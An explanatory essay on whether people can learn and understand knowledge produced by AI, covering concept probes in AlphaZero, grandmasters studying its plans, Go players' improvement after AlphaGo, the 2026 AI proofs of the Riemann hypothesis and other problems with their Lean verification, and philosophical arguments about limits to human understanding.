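In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. AlphaZero had learned only by playing itself, so any human concepts they found could not have come from human games.

They first expressed each concept as a calculation on the board. One concept was 1 if a player had both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from the handwritten formula in an old version of Stockfish, which scored such things as king safety and *mobility*, or how freely the pieces can move. The researchers then ran the network on about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the numbers z₁, z₂, … that one of its layers produced. Finally, they fitted a *linear probe*, which tries to predict the concept from a weighted sum of those numbers:

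g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b.

Fitting the probe changes only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, not the network. If the probe also works on new positions, the layer contains the concept in a form that a simple calculation can extract. McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved throughout training. They also applied probes to the raw board and to an untrained network. These probes did badly for many concepts, so the network must have developed the information during training.

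They found many human concepts in AlphaZero, at least in part. A separate analysis measured how strongly some of these concepts predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Those results and its choice of openings give a rough timeline of its learning over a million training steps.

| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | The number and value of the pieces, and control of space, begin to predict the evaluation |
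| 8,000 to 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to count, and count much more from about 32,000 |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network rapidly adopts standard opening moves |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces come close to those in chess books |

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, saw a similar order when he studied games between the saved versions, before he knew the other results. The version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of piece values and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000, which misjudged attacks on the king when it played the version from step 64,000.

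However, AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed differently from that of human players. Nearly all early recorded human games begin with the king's pawn moving two squares, and players gradually came to accept other first moves. AlphaZero began by giving every first move about the same probability, then narrowed its choice. Separate training runs also produced different results. In one famous opening, two runs gave a particular reply a probability of about 90%, while two others gave it less than 8%. Experts consider that reply and its main alternative about equally good.

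A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but not that it uses the concept to choose moves. A probe also can't find a concept that nobody has defined. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to predict from the network as AlphaZero grew stronger. For most concepts, probe accuracy stopped improving by about the tenth of the network's 20 main layers, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. Anything AlphaZero knows that people don't is more likely to be in those later layers.

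### Extracting what people don't know

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched those later layers for new concepts. To find knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late in training, they collected positions in which two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and other lines that it judges to be worse. Schut and colleagues recorded a layer's output at every step of the preferred line (z⁺) and of a worse one (z⁻). They then looked for a *concept vector* **v**, a list of weights like those of a probe, that gives the preferred line a higher total:

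minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small sets most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the layer's outputs. The method has to rule out the all-zero vector, which would satisfy the inequality without representing anything. Suppose a layer has two outputs, the preferred line produces (3, 1) and then (4, 1), and the worse line produces (2, 5) and then (1, 2). The vector (1, 0) works, because 3 is more than 2 and 4 is more than 1. The vector (0, 1) fails at the first step, because 1 is less than 5. Whatever the first output represents, the preferred line has more of it. For lines that succeed by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

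Many of the resulting vectors describe ideas that people already have, or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first filter was *teachability*. They found other positions, which they called prototypes, that satisfied the same inequalities. They trained a student on some of these prototypes and tested it on others. The student was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Some reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

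The second filter was *novelty*. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and worked out the main directions in which its outputs varied in each set. They tried to rebuild every concept vector from *k* directions of each kind and compared the errors:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero directions).

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. About 1.7% of the original vectors passed both filters.

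This is a sensible test of whether an idea is rare in human play, but it can't establish that no grandmaster knows the idea, because a player may understand a plan and seldom reach a position that calls for it. The two sets of games also differed only modestly overall. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer.

### The grandmaster study

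Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. Each of four top grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. Next, they saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

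| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. (The last entry may be 7 of 16, which fits both the gain stated in the paper and the percentage in the 2023 version by Schut and colleagues.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and continue to bring out pieces. This sacrifice leaves White better off with Black's pawn on its new square, but would lose without that weakness. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles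 beforehand and two of four afterwards.

The new puzzles are the study's main strength, because nobody could solve them by remembering AlphaZero's moves from the lesson. The study's most obvious weakness is its small size. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect and performance on the ten concepts that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise on eight or more about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But that average and the counts above imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the estimate is much less precise than reported. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

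Schut and colleagues also describe no control group for the grandmasters. For the network students, they checked whether training on random AlphaZero positions would have helped as much. Similar grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that part of the gain came from a general hint to look for quiet, unnatural moves. The researchers accept this possibility but think players this strong already look for such moves. Their argument is plausible, though the same players missed three quarters of the puzzles at first.

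### Move 37 and Go after AlphaGo

Go provides much more data, because thousands of players have been studying with superhuman programs for years. Their interest began with AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, especially move 37. Players had traditionally used the third line from the edge to secure territory and the fourth to build influence towards the centre. AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line, diagonally above one of Lee's stones, which seemed to allow him too much territory along the side.

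Schut and colleagues give move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. If so, that did not last long, because Fan Hui saw within seconds how the move connected with the rest of the board. It is harder to learn when to play such a move. Someone who copied it in every game would often give up territory and get nothing in return.

A year later the world's top player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master. He concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. AlphaGo Zero soon overtook Master, which showed that Master had not reached the limits of the game either.

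Researchers measure whether professionals have improved by using a strong program to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move played and after the program's own choice. If the estimates are 47% and 50%, the player's move was three percentage points worse. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves in Go was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in under two years at a gain of about two points per move, which adds up over the dozens of moves each player makes in a game. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

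A natural experiment points to AI as the cause of such a rise, though better training in general might also explain it. Players doing military service in the Korean army had no access to the new programs, and they did not improve significantly while their peers did. The army probably restricts other kinds of practice too, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it fits the timing of the rise.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They counted a move as novel if it led to a sequence not found in earlier recorded games. After superhuman programs arrived, novel moves became more common and, on average, better. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) describes the increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021 as remarkable, and notes that serious players now routinely use AI to review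 their games.

### Understanding or memory?

These results show that professionals play better moves, but not why. A move that is new in human records may be one the player copied from a program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that professionals' moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying the program's solutions and passing them on. The measure of move quality can't distinguish copying from understanding, because a copied move scores as well as one the player understands.

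Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest in the early stages of the game, where positions recur often enough for players to memorize them. By the middle of a game, players have nearly always reached a position that no one has seen before. Memorization therefore probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

Memorization is unlikely to account for everything people have learned from AI programs. A memorized sequence helps only until the opponent departs from it, and after that the player has to know what the moves were for. In Go, for example, AI programs popularized an early invasion of the corner. A player can memorize the first dozen moves, but the invasion gives the opponent a strong wall of stones facing the centre, and the player has to judge how much that wall is worth given the rest of the board.

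Shin Jin-seo needed both memory and judgement to beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He could memorize the long corner sequence he used in the second game, but he then had to hold his lead through positions he could not have prepared for.

Kellin Pelrine learned the ring attack by studying another program's games, and his success with it is stronger evidence of understanding. The bot he beat did not repeat the same game each time, so he must have grasped why the attack works and adapted it. However, the idea behind the attack is unusually easy to state.

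The grandmaster study falls between these cases. Solving unseen puzzles takes more than memory, but the players did not have to explain what the puzzles had in common, and the researchers had trouble explaining it themselves. They describe the concept behind the bishop move only loosely, as a way of exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims while improving one's own pieces. A grandmaster could have developed a better feel for such positions and still be able to pass it on only by showing someone else the same examples.

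### How much of the knowledge was tested?

The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed both filters, so their success on eight of 13 does not mean that people can learn about 60% of what AlphaZero knows. Testing only people who had passed a violin entrance exam would give a similarly misleading estimate of how many people can learn the violin.

The 1.7% of vectors that passed the filters does not measure the share that people could learn. The filters also removed familiar ideas and patterns that fitted a single position, some of which people already know or could easily learn. And a person with a good teacher might still understand a concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn from a few examples.

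The method could also have missed many concepts before any filtering. It finds only concepts that a weighted sum of a layer's outputs can capture, and it searches for a single concept behind each plan. It may find nothing useful if AlphaZero represents a concept through a more complicated combination of outputs, or if several concepts together lead to a plan.

Some of a program's strength may come from looking ahead at possible moves rather than from knowledge that people could learn. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was far weaker when it could not look ahead. Concepts can help people decide which lines to examine, but won't enable them to examine thousands of positions in five seconds. Even players who learned everything stored in the network could still lose badly to the full program.

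At least a few of AlphaZero's plans were probably new to the best human players, who could learn to find them from a handful of examples, but these studies don't show how common such plans are. To estimate that, researchers would have to teach a random sample of concepts, including those that failed the teachability filter, and compare the results with a control group. If players learned the concepts that had failed, that would show the filter was too strict. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the grandmasters had limited time and could not ask AlphaZero how it would respond to a different reply.

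## Do people understand the proofs AI produced in 2026?

Mathematicians understand some of the proofs AI produced in 2026 well and others hardly at all. They explained and improved one of the earliest, a disproof in geometry, within about a week. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed every computer check, but at the start of December nobody could yet explain the whole proof. So far, most of the difficulty comes from the proofs' length, poor writing and a shortage of experts with time to read them. There is little sign that the proofs contain ideas people can't grasp after studying them properly, but people have had only days or weeks to study the newest ones.

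### What Lean certifies

A theorem in Lean has two parts, a statement and a proof. A very simple one looks like this:

`theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`. The proof is the single word `rfl`, which makes Lean compute both sides and check that they match. Longer proofs combine earlier theorems, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have rewritten the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel applies its rules literally and is not a language model, so a proof it accepts is equally sound whether a person or an AI wrote it.

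People still have to check that a Lean statement means what mathematicians intend. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, sets 1/0 to 0. A theorem that overlooks such conventions can be true without saying what its author intended. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, and about 42% of them had Lean proofs by that Friday. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that only human experts can compare a Lean statement with the original. He added that some of the Lean statements appeared weaker than those in the papers, though he had not confirmed this himself.

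With the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison is manageable because the statement is short. For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The exceptions remove a point where the zeta function is infinite and the zeros that mathematicians already understood. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses full confidence in the proof on four grounds:

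1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

Mathematicians can use a certified theorem without knowing why it holds. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is off by less than (√x · ln x) / (8π). For the number of primes with up to 40 digits, the estimate is then correct to about 17 significant digits. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) says that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and these no longer rest on a guess. But Lean does not explain why the hypothesis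 is true. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, says that mathematicians wanted to know this and that practically no one doubted the hypothesis itself (reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*).

### Computer proofs before 2026

Mathematicians have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Appel and Haken showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of more than 1,800 arrangements of regions. A computer confirmed that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map. Other mathematicians later cut the list to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean. People understand the proof's strategy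 well, but they have no single reason that covers all the cases.

The Pythagorean triples proof of 2016 explains even less. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked how far one can colour the whole numbers red and blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour. Their computer found a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof filled about 200 terabytes. Nobody can say why the limit falls at 7,825, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the list of cases.

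The best-known AI proofs of 2026 use new constructions and chains of reasoning rather than long lists of cases like these, so people can learn more from them.

### A disproof that people quickly understood

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. Erdős found grids that give more than any fixed multiple of *n* once *n* is large enough, but he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, he conjectured that for every ε above zero, any large enough set of *n* points has at most n^(1+ε) such pairs.

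In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by constructing arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with more than n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, for some fixed δ above zero. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Within about a week, leading mathematicians had explained the argument and reused its ideas, and Will Sawin had improved the result.

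Improving a result or reusing its ideas is much better evidence of understanding than checking every step. A mathematician has to see where the original argument is weaker than it needs to be in order to strengthen the result, and which features of the original problem an idea depends on in order to reuse it. So the disproof was *not yet known* before May, and then became ordinary human knowledge.

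### The Unique Games proof

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A *unique game* is a puzzle with many variables, each of which takes one of *k* values. Each rule links two variables so that the value of either one determines the value of the other. With the ten values 0 to 9, a rule might be that *y* is 3 more than *x*, wrapping around from 9 to 0. If all the rules can hold together, you can easily solve the puzzle by choosing a value for one variable, following the rules to the others, and trying another value if they clash.

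The conjecture concerns puzzles in which a few rules conflict. If it is true, then for any small ε, and enough possible values for each variable, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which a share 1 − ε of the rules can hold together from those in which at most ε can. For ε = 0.01, that means telling 99% from 1%. A task is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is also NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation.

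Proofs in this field often encode each value as a long string of bits and test the string by reading only a few of its bits. Correct strings should nearly always pass the test (*completeness*), and strings far from any correct one should often fail it (*soundness*). The classic *long code* records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value. If the value has ten possibilities, the code is 2^10, or 1,024, bits long.

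Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years, and he published her first reactions to OpenAI's paper. She found that it contained a completely new code with a strange recursive construction, which she called "some alien craziness". The paper was so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without AI help. When she wanted the completeness and soundness claims for one component, GPT-6 Astra had to piece them together from all over the paper. The paper also relied on earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results.

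Her reactions date from the night of the release, before anyone could have studied the proof properly. They show that it was very hard to read, but not whether the new code is hard to understand. Some people in the field were well prepared to study it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists had rushed out a milestone result of their own when rumours of the AI proof began to spread in September. Moshkovitz also thought that a proof using a more natural code might still exist. People may therefore come to understand why the conjecture is true even if they never find OpenAI's proof illuminating.

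### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 5, 9, 13, 17. He published about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with almost no comments and no accompanying paper. He mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many news outlets repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called it a joke and apologized for the confusion.

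The argument grew out of a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler problem, counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero of high *multiplicity* at every solution. For example, (x − 2)^10 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at x = 2, because the factor (x − 2) appears ten times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if every solution counts ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

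Stepanov could use derivatives to establish the multiplicity, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Maier reports that Claude supplied the decisive idea, and that the chain's length grows like √X for a sum over the primes up to *X*.

Alpöge chose the general direction, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Hindustan Times, he drew on a machine-written summary to explain the parts Claude worked out, and he warned that his explanation might make no sense. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, Alpöge included, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

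People have since made some progress. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that puts the argument into the language of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, then reduces that bound to 13 simpler claims. It works through the simplest case in full but does not prove any of the 13 claims outright. The Lean code establishes the theorem, so only the human account of the proof is incomplete.

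By about the beginning of December, Rubinstein had also explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 2^100 is either zero or at least 2^100 in size, so if it must be smaller than 2^100, it is zero. This kind of conflict between divisibility and size leads to the estimates behind the ½ in the hypothesis. Root.cz also describes two detailed write-ups, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, that link the mathematics to the Lean code. AI did much of the writing, and no one has independently reviewed either in full.

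The Riemann proof is thus *checked but not yet understood*. People can follow an outline and one worked case, but not the whole argument.

### A human draft for comparison

Hours after Alpöge's release, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished 940-page draft of another attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked for almost 12 years without AI on a proof for an even larger family of functions. He said the draft was in no way fit for submission, but he released it because Alpöge had announced first.

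Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* describes a note on page 522 reminding Masullo to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems that remain unresolved. Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, considers the proof credible and without major gaps. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage doubts that the proof will succeed, but he gives little weight to the AI reports because chatbots often treat easily fixed errors as serious.

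Masullo's draft has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Alpöge's code. Masullo can explain what each part is for and answer questions about it, but nobody knows whether the argument works. If it does, experts will probably need months to confirm it. Conrad had already spent months reading drafts and sending comments, and the two men had planned about another year of work. The draft is not much shorter than the 1,155-page account of the AI proof, so human-written proofs aren't necessarily short.

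| Result | Computer check | What people could do with it | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | not needed for human acceptance | explain, improve and reuse it | about a week |
| Unique Games proof | Lean | pick out the main construction, with AI help | one night |
| Riemann proof | Lean and several other checkers | follow an outline and one case | about 11 days |
| Masullo's draft | none | ask the author about his plan; the main theorems are unfinished | a few days |

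The last column matters because a proof can seem mysterious when people simply haven't had time to read it. But people understood the unit distance disproof within a week, while they still did not understand the Riemann proof after 11 days.

### Length, writing, ideas and time

Length was the most obvious obstacle to understanding the Riemann proof, and the one that shrank fastest. Much of the original code rebuilt mathematics that a paper would cite. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the original code. Volunteers tried to delete everything the theorem didn't use, but they removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled.

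On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 the length of the original. Claude wrote the code under human direction. They expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for shortcuts between parts from separate files, and then compacted it again. Some sections needed entirely new arguments. Rubinstein confirmed that the short version proves the same five theorems. It would still fill 1,900 pages at 40 lines to a page. The team also published a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines.

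Bad writing can make even a short proof unreadable. In August, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that the Euler equations for frictionless fluids can break down. Lean accepted the proof, but Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that the AI's English explanation was barely readable. The two men had to work through it step by step and rewrite it for other researchers.

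Some of OpenAI's October papers were worse. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several papers in his field were too vague for him to identify a specific error. A Lean proof shows that a result is correct even when the paper explains it poorly, but without one, readers of a vague paper can't tell whether it contains a proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign.

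Even after someone shortens and rewrites a proof, its unfamiliar ideas remain, such as Moshkovitz's strange code or the long chain of theta lifts. The Riemann proof also combines parts of number theory that few people know equally well. Rubinstein's outline links the distribution of primes to elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. Specialists know each of these subjects, so the new part may be how the proof joins them. Teaching usually overcomes this kind of difficulty, but it can take years before one lecturer can present the whole argument.

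Expert time may be the scarcest resource. If a specialist needed one month for each of the 719 papers that OpenAI kept, they would take about 60 years. An algebraic topologist complained to Quanta Magazine that mathematicians were now expected either to check "all this garbage" or to concede that the conjectures had been proved. Lean reduces this work by checking that the proofs are correct, but someone still has to read the statements.

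Models also make mistakes that are unusually tiring to find. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians gave AI systems ten unpublished results to prove, and the systems at least partly solved about eight. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the systems also produced thousands of pages of worthless text, with some errors deep inside tedious calculations. Those models date from early 2026 and newer ones are much better, but better models produce proofs faster than people can read them.

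### Is a proof worth having if nobody understands it?

Many mathematicians agree with the Fields medalist William Thurston that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding". David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example from his own research. One of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts to express it. Other mathematicians later built on the concepts more than on the theorem. By this standard, the Unique Games proof will be much more valuable if its new code becomes useful to people than if they learn only that the conjecture is true.

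Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, sees a danger in obtaining theorems without learning why they are true. An opinion column in The New Indian Express quotes him as saying of Alpöge and Claude's work that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically". He compared it with strip-mining, which takes what is valuable and leaves the land barren. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because a proof should need new mathematics or an unexpected connection. Rubinstein's outline suggests that the proof contains such a connection, so part of Tao's complaint could soon be out of date.

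The other part of Tao's complaint is that famous open problems motivate people to develop new methods, and fewer may bother once an answer exists. Bessis thinks he caused a small case of this when he announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk but never wrote out the proof, because claiming the result removed anyone else's reason to do so. He also complains that mathematicians give the best jobs to people who prove hard theorems and little credit to those who explain them. If that doesn't change, too few people will read the finished proofs. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, has already changed it to direct attention towards why results are true.

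Conrad objected on grounds of responsibility, telling the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. An author's understanding has traditionally been one of the main reasons to trust a long proof, and other mathematicians could ask the author about any doubtful step. When an author releases a proof without fully understanding it, others have to work out the explanation themselves.

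Persiflage disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He argues that proof and understanding used to come together but are now separate, and that Alpöge did not claim the traditional kind of credit. I think this reply is compatible with part of Conrad's point, that Lean can replace an author as a reason to believe a theorem but can't answer questions about the ideas. A commenter on the post compared the proof to the classification of finite simple groups, which nobody fully understands either, though that proof had a specialist for every part.

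The Clay Mathematics Institute requires more than a computer check before it awards the Millennium Prize for the Riemann hypothesis. According to Business Standard, a proof must be published in a qualifying outlet, undergo at least two years of scrutiny and be generally accepted by mathematicians.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more optimistic. In his essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, he imagines a library in which superintelligent AIs have written down every possible proof. Howlett reports that Litt thinks mathematicians there would be thrilled and start reading rather than despair, because their job is to understand things. Persiflage applies this to the Riemann hypothesis, comparing Alpöge to someone who took a book off the shelf and concluding, "Now the work on RH can begin." He later agreed that the comparison gives Alpöge too little credit.

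In Litt's library, the proofs are correct and readers have time to study them. He knows that the real situation is messier, and described OpenAI's October papers as closer to "raw data" than to results. He answers the fear that mathematicians will have nothing left to do, but not Tao's worry that fewer people will want to do the work.

### Can AI explain its own proofs?

Some people expect AI to remove the obstacles to understanding that it has created. Alpöge predicted that others would greatly simplify his proof, and five days later Sernau's group had done so. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that an AI can first find any proof that works and then look for a better one, while a computer confirms that each change preserves the result. AI also helped Moshkovitz navigate the Unique Games paper and helped Rubinstein write his guide.

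Shortening a proof is easier to automate than explaining it, because Lean can check a shorter proof but cannot check whether an explanation is illuminating, or even whether an English summary matches the code. Alpöge's warning about his own machine-written summary shows the risk. The shortest proof may also not be the clearest, which is presumably why Sernau's group published an edition four times as long for people to read.

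One way to test an explanation is to ask its readers a new question, such as which steps of the Riemann proof would fail for a different function. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that its code compiles and relies on three assumed theorems, though Root.cz notes that people still had to compare these with the published versions. The extension is good evidence that the method can be reused, but it would be evidence of human understanding only if a person could explain, without asking an AI, what had to change and why the rest still worked.

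## Could some knowledge be beyond any human, even with help?

Nobody has yet identified any knowledge that is *beyond any human*, and thinkers disagree about whether such knowledge could exist. The physicist David Deutsch argues that it can't, because minds differ only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with tools. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky expect that human minds, like those of other animals, cannot form some concepts. Deutsch has a good argument that people could carry out any computation, but a weaker one that they could understand it. McGinn and Chomsky make such limits plausible but don't prove that any exist.

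### Deutsch's universal explainers

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch claims that people can explain anything that can be explained, which makes them *universal explainers*. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, compresses the argument into two sentences. With the steps he leaves to his other work, it runs as follows:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
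3. As hardware, brains therefore differ from other thinking machines only in speed and memory.
4. Technology can raise people's speed and memory to the level of any other mind.
5. People also have the software to create explanations, and no subject is closed to it.
6. People can therefore understand anything that any other mind can.

Premise 2 relies on the 1930s discovery that a few simple operations are enough to build all the others. For example, a machine that can add but not multiply can still work out 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens. Similarly, a person with enough paper could follow any program's instructions, however slowly. The forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reprints a passage in which Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone.

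Premise 5 is harder to defend. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*David Deutsch*), Deutsch said that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could rewire its neurons. If so, apes have universal hardware and still don't understand quantum theory, so the hardware isn't enough. People must have a program that apes lack, and the human program might lack something too. In his book, Deutsch guesses that there is no higher level to reach, because creativity and consciousness seem to have arrived together in a single jump, but he calls this a tentative assumption.

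The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that a realm only superhumans could explain would be no better than the supernatural, and that we might as well have kept the Greek gods. This doesn't answer Rees, because quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural, and something beyond people could be equally ordinary to a different mind.

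Patel asked whether the argument covers all people. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that when so many people are affected, the cause must be software, meaning their culture and what they have wanted to learn, except in cases of brain damage. He mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work.

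That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a defender can blame almost any failure to learn on motivation or culture. In an online discussion that DragonGod started about whether humans are universal learners, one participant asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner, and why having ten points fewer would remove that ability while having ten points more would only save time. If there is no sharp boundary, the ability comes in degrees, and a mind could have more of it than the cleverest human.

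### Minds that lack a concept

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls this kind of limit *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to a property or theory, in his sense, if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. He describes an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but however long it had, it could never form the idea of a molecule, even though molecules exist.

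McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why it produces experiences, and considers two ways to find it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Observation shows us the brain as an object in space, and explaining what we observe there requires only more physical properties, not the one that explains experience. If all our concepts of the brain and consciousness come from these two sources, we will not form a concept of that property.

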